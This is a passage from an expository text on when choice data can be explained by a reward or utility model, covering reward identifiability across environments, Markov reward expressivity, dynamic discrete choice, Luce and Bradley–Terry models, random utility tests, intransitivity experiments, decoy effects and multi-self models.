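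If we see the same person in two environments, we can ask for a single reward that explains both policies. Suppose the commuter moves to a second town, which is just like the first except that the evening bus breaks down half the time and leaves the commuter at the office. In the morning, the bus and the train both still lead to the office, so if one reward explains both policies, the odds between them must be the same in both towns. If the commuter takes the bus on 80% of mornings in the first town and 50% in the second, no shared reward exists, although infinitely many rewards explain each policy separately.

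If the morning odds do match, any change in the evening odds shows how much the commuter minds being stuck at the office, which settles how the value of being at the office compares with the value of being at home. Both rewards in the table above fit the first town, but they make different predictions about the second.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors, the shared reward "either does not exist" or is unique up to a constant. The reward formula holds in each environment, with a separate V for each. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for every state and action, or nk equations in 2n unknown values. Rolland and colleagues show that a shared reward is unique up to a constant exactly when this linear system has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant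 to the reward shifts the values without changing any choice. The two policies must therefore satisfy at least nk − (2n − 1) = n(k − 2) + 1 conditions for a shared reward to exist. For the two towns, n = 2 and k = 2, so there is one condition, the match between the mornings. With four states and three actions, there are at least five conditions, and a pair of noisy policies picked at random will almost certainly violate them.

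Exact maximisation is more forgiving, since the constant reward survives any number of environments. The useful test is whether anything else survives too.

The same problem can arise within one environment if the person has a deadline. Suppose a hotel guest stays for two days and chooses between the pool and the museum on each. If neither choice affects what is available the next day, a fixed reward gives the same choice probabilities on both days. No fixed reward therefore fits a guest who goes to the pool with a probability of 80% on the first day and 50% on the second. Cao and colleagues point out that an arbitrary policy may have no fixed reward that fits it, but always has one that can change over time. When no fixed reward fits, the person's tastes may have changed, or the modeller may have misjudged the transitions or how the person plans.

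### Sets of acceptable policies

So far, the data have been the frequencies of actions in each state. We might instead know that several whole policies are acceptable and that all others are worse. Suppose the commuter buys a return ticket every morning for either the bus or the train, and it isn't valid on the other. Taking the bus both ways and taking the train both ways are equally good, and mixing the two is worse.

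No reward on these two states and two actions makes exactly those two policies optimal. A policy that takes action a in the morning and b in the evening earns r(home, a) + γ r(office, b) each day, and its total over all days is proportional to this. So if we add the totals of the two acceptable policies, we get the same sum as for the two mixtures:

(bus, bus) + (train, train) = (bus, train) + (train, bus).

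If both acceptable policies reach the highest possible total M, the totals of the two mixtures also add up to 2M. Neither total can exceed M, so both equal M and the mixtures are optimal too. This holds for every discount factor γ.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the opposite case, in which the agent must take a different action in each of the two states. They also describe a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal from every square, then left and right are both optimal actions in every square. Going left in some squares and right in others is therefore optimal too.

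In most of their analysis, Abel and colleagues compare policies only by their totals from a fixed starting state. This creates another, less interesting kind of failure. If two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, no reward can make one better than the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, so under that interpretation nobody could strictly prefer one to the other. The return-ticket example can't be dismissed this way, because every policy in it visits both home and office. Abel and colleagues note that their version of the example still has no rationalising reward if we compare totals from every state.

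We could also relax the requirement that all acceptable policies be equally good, and require only that each be better than every unacceptable one. This helps, for example, when the commuter may do anything except take the train both ways. No reward makes the three acceptable policies equal and still better than the fourth, but a reward of 1 for the bus and 0 for the train puts all three above it. It doesn't help with the tickets, because if both acceptable policies were better than both mixtures, their totals would add up to more than the mixtures' totals, which contradicts the equation.

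Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists. For each acceptable policy, it calculates the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's expected discounted reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it is linear in the rewards. The algorithm does the same for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then uses linear programming to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and make the gap between that value and the best fringe policy's value as large as possible. If the gap is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that no suitable reward exists.

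Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any suboptimal policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving at each step. Any such path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one passes through the fringe. In the ticket example, the fringe is the two mixtures. Each would have to fall short of the acceptable policies by the gap, but the equation makes the two shortfalls add up to zero, so no positive gap is possible.

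To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no rationalising reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one. They caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. They also prove that a set of policies can have a rationalising reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

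These results are about tasks that a designer might want to specify. If a person demonstrates one deterministic policy, there is always a reward that rationalises it. But a learner could run into the problem by pooling demonstrations from different people. If half of a group of commuters always use bus tickets and the other half always use train tickets, an observer who counts actions will see an even split in both the morning and the evening. The formula for noisy policies fits these frequencies perfectly, but it also predicts that half of all round trips mix the bus and the train, which nobody in the group does.

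The state "at the office" doesn't include which ticket the commuter holds. If we split it into "at the office with a bus ticket" and "at the office with a train ticket", we can reward using the ticket. Similarly, the diner's choices made sense once we took into account what he had learned from the menu. But if the state includes everything that has happened so far, no state ever occurs twice, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person did fits any deterministic behaviour. Abel and colleagues also doubt that it is reasonable to learn a reward that depends on the whole history, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) takes up the same two-state example and considers rewards made up of several numbers instead of one.

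### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists have a different explanation for why the commuter sometimes takes the train. In a dynamic discrete choice model, people maximise exactly, but they know things that the economist doesn't. Perhaps the bus was late this morning, or the commuter wanted to read. The full reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where only the commuter sees the shock ε(a). John Rust introduced the standard version in 1987, extending Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices.

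Rawat and Rust explain that the standard version makes three assumptions about the shocks. First, they add to the reward. Second, they are independent over time given the observed state, and they affect the next state only through the action. Third, they follow an extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, which simplifies the mathematics. Under these assumptions, the chance of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where σ measures the size of the shocks and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking that action, excluding its current shock. The equations are the same as for the entropy-regularised agent, with σ in place of λ.

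The two models explain differently why people's behaviour varies. In one, the commuter has a reason we can't see for each choice, while in the other the commuter likes to be unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anybody would care about the entropy of their own policy. But the two models give identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions could favour one explanation over the other.

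The equivalence also means the reward formula applies to economists' models. It works for any discount factor and any beliefs about what each action leads to, so with unrestricted rewards we can't learn from the choice frequencies whether the commuter is patient or has accurate beliefs. Economists usually fix the discount factor in advance and assume "rational expectations", meaning people's beliefs match the true probabilities. These assumptions help determine the reward, but we can't test them using the choice frequencies.

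Economists often go further and assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. This fixes the n numbers that the formula leaves free, so every policy with positive probabilities has exactly one reward. Sometimes there is a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues on readers of serialised fiction, who can always stop reading and get nothing more from the story. But they warn that choosing an anchor is "far from innocuous". Suppose an economist sets the reward for the train to zero both in the morning and in the evening. This assumes that the evening train is exactly as pleasant as the morning one, and the commuter never makes a choice that could show otherwise. The model will fit the commuter's choices in the first town perfectly whether or not the assumption is true. If it is false, the model may mispredict what the commuter does in the second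 town, where the evening bus breaks down.

Other assumptions do have testable consequences. The table lists what each one rules out when we know the transition probabilities and don't restrict the reward any further.

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Extreme-value shocks | Only probabilities of exactly zero |
| A particular discount factor, or rational expectations | Nothing further |
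| A known reward for one action in each state | Nothing further |
| Fewer than n(k − 1) reward parameters | Most policies |
| The same reward in two environments | Most pairs of policies |
| Shocks that are independent over time | Past choices that help to predict the current one, given the state |

The last of these, the independence of shocks, can fail even when the frequencies in every state fit perfectly. In the group of commuters with return tickets, we can predict with certainty how someone will travel in the evening from how they travelled in the morning. If shocks were independent, the morning choice would not improve our prediction once we knew that the commuter was at the office. An economist who looks at whole journeys can therefore reject the model that fitted the separate frequencies. Rawat and Rust describe the independence assumption as restrictive and attribute it to computational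 convenience. Some methods allow shocks to persist, but estimation with them is still burdensome.

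## Which choice frequencies can a noisy reward model explain?

The commuter has the same menu every morning, bus or train, so a noisy model with an unrestricted reward can fit any split between them. Such a model is easier to refute when an option appears on several menus. If the commuter chooses between bus and train on some mornings, train and bicycle on others, and bicycle and bus on the rest, each vehicle's reward has to fit two frequencies at once.

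In the simplest noisy model, a person takes option x from menu S with probability

P(x, S) = exp(r(x)) / (the sum of exp(r(y)) over every option y in S).

This is the Luce model, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. For one-off choices, it is the same as Boltzmann rationality with β absorbed into the reward. For a menu of two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

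### Constant odds

Dividing P(x, S) by P(y, S) cancels the sum and leaves exp(r(x) − r(y)), so the odds between two options never depend on the rest of the menu. This is Luce's axiom, the version of IIA that applies to frequencies. *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer, 2020) points out that a more complicated reward function doesn't remove this restriction. A neural network with any number of layers still gives each option a single score, and the odds depend only on the two scores.

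Conversely, suppose the odds between any two options are the same on every menu containing both, and every option has a positive probability of being chosen from the full menu. Let r(x) be the logarithm of x's probability on the full menu. On a smaller menu, the remaining options keep the same odds, so their probabilities are those from the full menu scaled up to add to 1, which is Luce's formula. Checking for constant odds is therefore a complete test when we know the choice frequencies for every menu.

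A sensible person can easily violate the Luce model's requirement that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. In a standard example, a commuter takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, and then the bus company paints half its buses red and half blue. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so he still takes the train half the time and each colour of bus a quarter of the time. But if the train and a bus of either colour are equally likely when they are the only two options, the Luce model gives each of the three a third. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Amos Tversky demonstrated in the 1970s that adding a similar option changes people's odds between the original ones.

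### Odds around a cycle

Preference learning often uses only pairs, so there is no larger menu to compare them with. Write p(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of a over b are r(a) − r(b). If we go from a to b to c and back to a, every reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

log[p(a, b)/p(b, a)] + log[p(b, c)/p(c, b)] + log[p(c, a)/p(a, c)] = 0.

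This condition is sufficient too. We can pick any option z, give it a reward of zero, and give every other option x a reward equal to its log odds against z. The condition for x, y and z then implies that the log odds of x over y are r(x) − r(y), as the model requires. So if we have seen every pair, we only need to check cycles of three options. If some pairs are missing, we have to check longer cycles as well.

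With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise frequencies but only n − 1 independent differences in reward to explain them, so the frequencies must satisfy (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent conditions. That is one condition for three options and 36 for ten, and the conditions are quite strict. Someone who chooses a over b 80% of the time, and b over c 80% of the time, has odds of 4 to 1 for each choice, so the odds of a over c must be 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they choose a over c only 90% of the time, they don't fit the model, even though they clearly prefer a to b and b to c.

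Suppose that someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with a probability of 2/3. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this example to show that there may be no rewards for three language model responses that explain these choices. Each choice has odds of 2 to 1, so the log odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but they would have to add up to zero for such rewards to exist.

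Changing the noise distribution doesn't avoid the problem. In any model where the option with the higher reward is chosen more than half the time, these frequencies would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Assuming, as Christiano and colleagues do, that raters answer at random 10% of the time doesn't help either, because random answers move a probability towards one half but never past it.

### A different ordering each day

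*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her two of three places. She chooses the alumni centre (a) over the business library (b) in 20 of 30 meetings, the library over the coffee shop (c) in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30. The student wonders whether she is rational. She explains that she picks the place closest to where she has been teaching.

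| Day | Order of distance, closest first | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | a, b, c | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wednesday | b, c, a | No | Yes | Yes |
| Friday | c, a, b | Yes | No | Yes |

With an equal mixture of the orderings abc, bca and cab, she prefers a to b on two days out of three, and likewise b to c and c to a. This produces the 2/3 cycle exactly, although her preferences on any one day do not form a cycle.

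This is a random utility model, in which each choice maximises an ordering drawn from a probability distribution that is the same for every menu. The Luce model is a special case, because we can get it by adding an independent extreme-value shock to each option's reward, as economists do in dynamic discrete choice, and each draw of the shocks ranks the options. So random utility models can explain everything that Luce models can, and some things that Luce models can't, such as the advisor's meetings.

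The distribution has to be the same for every menu, or the model could explain any choice frequencies. If the student offered a or b only on Mondays, b or c only on Wednesdays, and c or a only on Fridays, the advisor would complete the cycle every time. A careful experimenter therefore shuffles the menus so that a person's state of mind is unrelated to the menu offered.

When the distribution is the same, there is a limit to how strong a cycle can be. No ordering can put a above b, b above c and c above a, so the advisor can make at most two of those three choices on any day. It follows that

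p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) ≤ 2.

By the triangle inequality, the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a sum to at most 2 in any random utility model. (Applying the inequality to the reverse cycle shows that the sum is at least 1.) If each probability is 2/3, the sum is exactly 2, so every ordering in the mixture has to agree with two of the three choices. Only abc, bca and cab (best option first) do, and only equal weights on them give 2/3 for each pair. If each probability is 0.8, the sum is 2.4, and no random utility model fits.

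In the story, another student has an advisor who chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. If a is closer than b 90% of the time and b is closer than c 90% of the time, both must be true at least 80% of the time, so he should choose a over c at least 80% of the time rather than 70%. His choices still look more rational than the other advisor's because the majority choices agree with the ordering abc. The table compares the two advisors with the 0.8 cycle and with a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model.

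| a over b | b over c | c over a | Sum of log odds | Sum of probabilities | Bradley–Terry fits | Random utility fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 5.9% | 0 | 1.66 | Yes | Yes |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 2.08 | 2.00 | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 3.55 | 2.10 | No | No |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 4.16 | 2.40 | No | No |

Three frequencies picked at random satisfy the triangle inequalities two thirds of the time but almost certainly violate the Bradley–Terry condition. Passing the random utility test with only three options is therefore weak evidence. Someone who flips a coin for every choice also passes both tests, since equal rewards give every option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, found that language models satisfied the triangle inequalities more often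 at higher sampling temperatures, probably because higher temperatures push every probability towards one half.

Regenwetter and colleagues note that the triangle inequalities are necessary and sufficient for pairwise data with up to five options. With six or more, additional conditions are needed. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) cites a proof by Fishburn and Falmagne that no finite set of simple conditions is enough for every number of options.

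### Larger menus

If we know the choice frequencies from larger menus, we can also test regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises another option's share. Random utility implies regularity because any ordering that puts steak at the top of a long menu also puts it at the top of any shorter menu that includes it. For the diner who orders steak only when frog's legs are available, adding frog's legs raises steak's share from 0 to 100%, the largest possible violation, so day-to-day variation in his tastes doesn't explain his choices.

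The triangle inequality follows from regularity. In the 0.8 cycle, each option is chosen only 20% of the time in one of its pairs, so by regularity it can be chosen at most 20% of the time when all three are available. The three shares would then add up to at most 60%, but they must total 100% because the person has to choose something. In the 2/3 cycle, each option can have up to a third, so the shares can add up to exactly 100%.

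Regularity is sufficient for a random utility model to exist when there are three options, but not when there are four. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose either drink from any pair of tea, coffee, juice and water, and chooses from three of the larger menus as follows.

| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | 50% | 25% | 25% | |
| Tea, coffee, water | 50% | 25% | | 25% |
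| All four | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Choices from the two remaining menus of three split evenly. These frequencies have no random utility explanation, even though no drink's share rises when we add another. The person chooses tea half the time when the only alternative is coffee, and just as often when we add juice, so whenever they prefer tea to coffee they must also prefer it to juice. The same reasoning applies to water, so they should choose tea half the time from all four.

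The Block–Marschak conditions catch failures like this one. For an option a in a set A, *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the formula

BM(a, A) = the sum of (−1)^k P(a, B) over every menu B that contains A,

where k is the number of options in B that aren't in A. If a is tea and A is tea and coffee, this is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4.

Under a random utility model, BM(a, A) is the probability that the person ranks everything outside A above a, and a above everything else in A. In the example, that means ranking juice and water above tea, and tea above coffee. We start with the probability that tea ranks above coffee, then subtract the cases where tea also ranks above juice and the cases where it also ranks above water. This subtracts the cases where tea ranks above all three twice, so we add them back once. The result is −1/4, which cannot be a probability, so no random utility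 model fits.

Henry Block and Jacob Marschak showed that none of these numbers can be negative if a random utility model fits. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits Jean-Claude Falmagne with proving the converse in 1978. If all the numbers are nonnegative, we can build an ordering from the top down. We draw the first option using the shares from the full menu and cross it off. Whenever a set A remains, we draw the next option a with probability proportional to BM(a, A). The numbers for the draws that lead to a set have the same total as the numbers for the draws from it, so orderings built this way reproduce the observed frequencies.

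More than one distribution of orderings may fit the same choice frequencies. With four options, half abcd and half badc gives the same frequencies on every menu as half abdc and half bacd. In the first mixture, the person prefers c to d exactly when they prefer a to b, and in the second, exactly when they prefer b to a. We can't tell from any menu which mixture is right, because we never see both preferences in one choice.

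Falmagne's theorem needs frequencies from every menu. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a more general condition that also covers incomplete records. For any list of choices from menus, with repeats allowed, the sum of their observed probabilities can't exceed the largest number of choices on the list that a single ordering would make. The triangle inequality is the case where the list is a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {c, a}, of which an ordering can make at most two. The condition is hard to use because, as *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out, it generally involves infinitely many inequalities, many of them redundant.

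### Noise in the sample

These conditions apply to true probabilities, but an experiment gives us only estimates. Suppose the advisor had completed each step of the cycle in 21 meetings out of 30 instead of 20. The proportions would add up to 2.1, above the limit. But if each true probability were 2/3, 63 or more of the 90 choices would follow the cycle about 29% of the time, so this result would be no reason to reject random utility. If she had completed each step 24 times out of 30, the excess would be much harder to attribute to chance, because 72 or more choices would follow the cycle less than 1% of the time.

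A general test works the same way. It finds the member of the family closest to the data, measures the remaining misfit, and calculates how often sampling alone would produce a misfit at least that large. The closest member usually lies on the boundary of what the family can explain, where the standard formulas give the wrong p-value. For example, one person's choices in Regenwetter and colleagues' analysis violated a single triangle inequality, with a misfit of 0.71. The usual chi-squared test with one degree of freedom would give a p-value of 0.40. But if the true probabilities are exactly on the boundary, about half of all samples will fall on the permitted side and have no misfit, so the correct p-value is 0.20. When several inequalities meet near the closest point, the correction depends on the angles between them.

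Counting violations cannot replace this kind of test, because a count ignores their size. Another person violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities for five options, but so slightly that the p-value was 0.34.

Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye's *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) develops a test for a harder case, in which different shoppers face different prices and no one is observed twice. If every shopper in the earlier coffee and tea example spends €5, some of the bundles they can buy under each set of prices would have cost less than €5 under the other. A shopper who satisfies GARP can buy such a bundle under one set of prices but not under both. If 60% of shoppers do so under each set, the shares add up to 120%, which no population of consistent shoppers could have produced.

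With more goods and more sets of prices, listing all the inequalities becomes difficult. Kitamura and Stoye list the types of consistent shopper instead. They divide each budget into pieces, grouping bundles that are affordable under the same other budgets. Each way of choosing one piece from every budget without violating revealed preference is a type, and there are finitely many types. A computer then finds the mixture of types whose predicted shares are closest to the observed ones. To judge whether the remaining distance is too large to be sampling noise, they simulate many samples from a population that satisfies the model, adjusting for the boundary problem, and measure the distance in each sample.

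Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that individual shoppers are consistent. If, under each of two sets of prices, half of them buy a bundle that would have been cheaper under the other set, the two shares add up to exactly 100%. The model can explain this with two groups of consistent shoppers, but the same half might have bought such a bundle both times, which would make their choices inconsistent.

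### Do people choose in cycles?

The best-known evidence of cycles comes from an experiment that Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 and take the larger prize, but to notice a difference of 4/24 and take the better chance. They would then prefer each gamble to the next, but prefer the last to the first.

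*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tversky gave 18 students a pretest and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with unrelated choices in between, and played one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end of each session. Tversky looked for cycles in each person's majority choices and reported significant ones for five of the eight.

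His analysis has two problems. First, he used the wrong statistical distribution. Geoffrey Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found a significant violation for only one person, although Ranyard and colleagues found three with more accurate methods. Second, a majority cycle doesn't show that a person ever has a cyclical preference, as we saw with the advisor's meetings. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequalities. Six of the eight people violated at least one, but only one person's violation was clearly more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.01). Another was borderline at p = 0.05.

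They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't selected in advance. Each made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, another had equal expected values, and the third offered prizes like sandwiches and film rentals. Only 2 of the 54 tests were significant, about what a 5% false-positive rate would produce. But both came from the same student, with a p-value below 0.01 each time, so that student may well have been a real exception.

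How reassuring this is depends on how well the test detects violations. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the permitted region, and the test detected 76.6% of them. But many of those probabilities were probably far from the boundary, and the test would be less likely to detect someone whose cycle was only slightly too strong.

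Ranyard and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion when they combined Tversky's experiment with four replications. Data were available for only 90 of the 116 participants, because two of the studies had screened out the other 26. For each of the 90, the researchers compared several models, including one in which a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. For 18 people, the best-fitting model violated the triangle inequalities, and a Bayesian analysis raised the number to 27. Only one of the 27 came from Regenwetter and colleagues' replication.

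They also tried to predict who would choose in cycles, using a pretest or a separate set of choices by the same person. A model with a majority cycle fitted best for 19 of the 29 people they had flagged, but for only 4 of the 31 they hadn't. Noise can't easily explain this difference. But about 15 people had majority cycles weak enough to satisfy the triangle inequalities, so random utility could still explain their choices. Most people's repeated choices between gambles appear to fit a random utility model, while a substantial minority's appear not to, at least for gambles that Tversky designed to elicit cyclic choices.

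A person can change their mind often and still pass the test. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe made choices that varied from one occasion to the next, but the variation was compatible with a mixture of orderings.

### Decoys

Experiments with larger menus have challenged random utility more directly. Luce once observed that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had yet violated. Then Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found a violation, the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the options makes people more likely to choose that option.

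*Deviations of rational choice* describes an example by Itamar Simonson and Tversky. When they offered one group $6 or a nice pen, 36% took the pen. When they also offered a second group a less attractive pen, 46% took the nice pen, 52% the money and 2% the less attractive pen. No mixture of orderings can explain an increase from 36% to 46%. The red and blue buses also violate the Luce model, but random utility can explain them because no option's share rises. With only 100 people in each group, an increase of 10 points would occur by chance 7 or 8% of the time, so the case for the attraction effect depends mostly on how often other experiments have found it.

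*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists experiments that found the effect in choices between gambles, in visual judgements, in animals and in slime mould. But it also cites work by Frederick, Lee and Baskin and by Yang and Lynn, who failed to reproduce the effect with realistic options. Their results cast doubt on the effect in consumer choice. Perhaps the results differ because laboratory experiments often describe each option with two numbers, which makes it easy to see that the decoy is worse on both, while few products in a shop are so easy to compare.

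When the effect does appear, it can be small and vary from person to person. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose between options with a decoy present, and on average 52% of their choices went to the option it was meant to help, where no effect would have given 50%. Individual figures ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven people differed significantly from 50%, and two of those avoided the option that the decoy should have helped. If nobody ever takes the decoy, even a small change in the original shares violates regularity, because neither share may rise and the two must still add up to 100%. Still, a learner that ignored an average effect of two percentage points would lose little accuracy, though it could be badly wrong about some individuals.

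Real purchases offer some support for the effect. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, a 2025 analysis of a large set of British wine sales, found that customers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and that this preference was stronger when the wines beat a larger share of the alternatives. Frequent wine buyers showed much less of this bias. The study presents its results as violations of IIA, which would count against the Luce model but not necessarily against random utility. Showing a violation of regularity would require evidence that the same wine gained customers when a worse one was added to the shelf.

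People may also learn something from the decoy. In experiments on the attraction effect and two other phenomena, *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* found that the strength of each effect matched how informative its cue was. If being better than a decoy usually means that an option is good, it makes sense to choose that option more often, just as the frog's legs gave the diner a reason to order steak. A reward model could represent this by letting an option's reward depend on the menu. But if that dependence is unrestricted, the model could fit any positive frequencies, for the same reason that an unrestricted reward can fit any noisy policy.

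## Can several conflicting selves explain every choice pattern?

A reward that depends freely on the menu can fit any choices, so economists and psychologists look for a more specific reason why the menu matters. One possible reason is that people want conflicting things. *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015) gives the example of a man dividing a dollar with someone else. He can keep all of it, 75 cents or 50 cents. Given any two of these options he takes the larger amount, but given all three he keeps 75 cents. No single ranking of the options fits, because removing the 50-cent option changes his choice. But his choices make sense if he is both selfish and fair-minded, and sees 75 cents as a compromise when both extremes are available.

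Economists call each of these preferences a self. Some models have one self for emotion and another for deliberation, while others have one for each attribute of a product, such as a car's safety and fuel economy. An aggregation rule combines the selves into a choice. The man with the dollar, for example, has both motives every time he chooses. In a random utility model, by contrast, only one ordering is active at a time, selected at random.

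### One ordering for each menu

Kalai and colleagues use several orderings but apply only one to each menu, with no restriction on which one. With n options, n orderings are always enough, because we can write one with steak at the top, one with chicken at the top, and so on. Whatever someone takes from a menu, the ordering with that option at the top explains the choice.

We can also manage with one fewer ordering, n − 1 in total. Let b be an option that the person doesn't take from the full menu. For every other option a, we write down an ordering with a first and b second. If the person takes an option other than b, the ordering with that option first explains it. If they take b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option x is missing, and the ordering with x first and b second explains the choice.

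The result can be artificial, as with the diner who takes steak from the full menu. If b is chicken, the first ordering ranks steak first, then chicken, then frog's legs, and the second reverses this. The second explains why he takes chicken when the only alternative is steak, but it ranks frog's legs first even though he never orders them. The more natural explanation uses one ordering for menus that include frog's legs and another for menus that don't. That is also two orderings, so we can't tell which explanation is right by counting orderings.

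With many options, most choice functions need all n − 1 orderings. To see why, suppose n − 2 were enough. We can assume that each has a different top option, because if two share one, we can move it to the bottom of one of those orderings. Then two options, a and b, are never at the top. Let T be the set of top options in the orderings that rank a above b. We can assume that T contains at most half of the top options, because otherwise we could swap the names of a and b. The person can then never choose a from a menu that includes a, b and all of T, because every ordering with its top option in T ranks that option above a, and every other ordering ranks b above a.

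With 20 options, at least 512 menus fit this description. If someone picked at random from each, the chance of never taking a would be at most 0.95⁵¹², or about 4 in a trillion. There are fewer than 420 million ways to choose a, b and T, so 18 orderings can explain less than 0.2% of choice functions. Kalai and colleagues prove that this share tends to zero as the number of options grows. The bound of n − 1 is therefore tight, at least for more than 19 options.

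They propose measuring how meaningful the explanation is by the smallest number of orderings that can explain the choices. Some procedures can be explained with only a few. For example, if a recruiter always hires the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants, one ordering for each field is enough.

Explaining the choices of a customer who always buys the second-cheapest of the available wines takes log₂ n preference orderings for n wines, rounded up. If four wines are numbered from cheapest to most expensive, the orderings 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2, each from most to least preferred, are enough, because every choice is the top-ranked available wine in at least one of them. But neither ordering captures the likely reason for the choices, which is that the cheapest wine may be undrinkable.

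A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale needs far more orderings, somewhere between 41 and 91 for 100 candidates, compared with seven for 100 wines. In an earlier version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues conclude that multiple orderings are "not a meaningful explanation" of the median voter. They suggest that the voter may have two opposed orderings and try to balance them on every menu. Their model can't represent this because it uses only one ordering to choose from each menu.

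In *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022) call the model "non-testable" and object that the chooser can select whichever ordering gives the desired result. In their own model, every self votes on every menu, and some choice patterns remain unexplained however many selves vote.

### A rule fixed in advance

The simplest way to balance several selves is to add up their utilities with fixed weights. The sum is just another utility function, so, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, this rule always satisfies IIA. A model with several selves can explain a violation only if the influence of at least some of them depends on the menu.

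Ambrus and Rozen (2015) study rules of this kind in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*. The modeller fixes the rule before seeing any choices and can then adjust only the selves. Each self has numerical utilities, so the strength of its preferences matters.

For example, suppose a self has more influence when its utilities for the options on the menu are further apart. Each self scores an option by multiplying its utility for that option by the difference between its highest and lowest utilities on the menu. The person chooses the option with the highest total score. Rosenfeld and colleagues list a similar rule, which they attribute to Tversky's 1969 work on cyclic choices.

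The table gives the utilities of five selves who together can make the diner take chicken over steak without affecting his other choices.

| Self | Chicken | Steak | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

When the menu is steak and chicken, the first self's utilities differ by 8, so it gives steak 8 × 8 = 64 points and chicken none. The fourth self gives chicken 15 × 15 = 225 points. Adding the points from all five selves gives these totals for each menu.

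| Menu | Chicken | Steak | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak, chicken | 233 | 217 | |
| Chicken, frog's legs | 226 | | 226 |
| Steak, frog's legs | | 98 | 98 |
| All three | 234 | 234 | 234 |

Chicken beats steak by 16 points when they are the only two dishes, and every other menu is a tie. A sixth self, with utilities of 2 for steak, 1 for chicken and 0 for frog's legs, breaks the three ties in favour of the diner's choices, which are steak from the full menu, steak over frog's legs, and chicken over frog's legs. This self prefers steak to chicken by only one point, so chicken still wins when they are the only two dishes. The six selves together therefore reproduce all of his choices.

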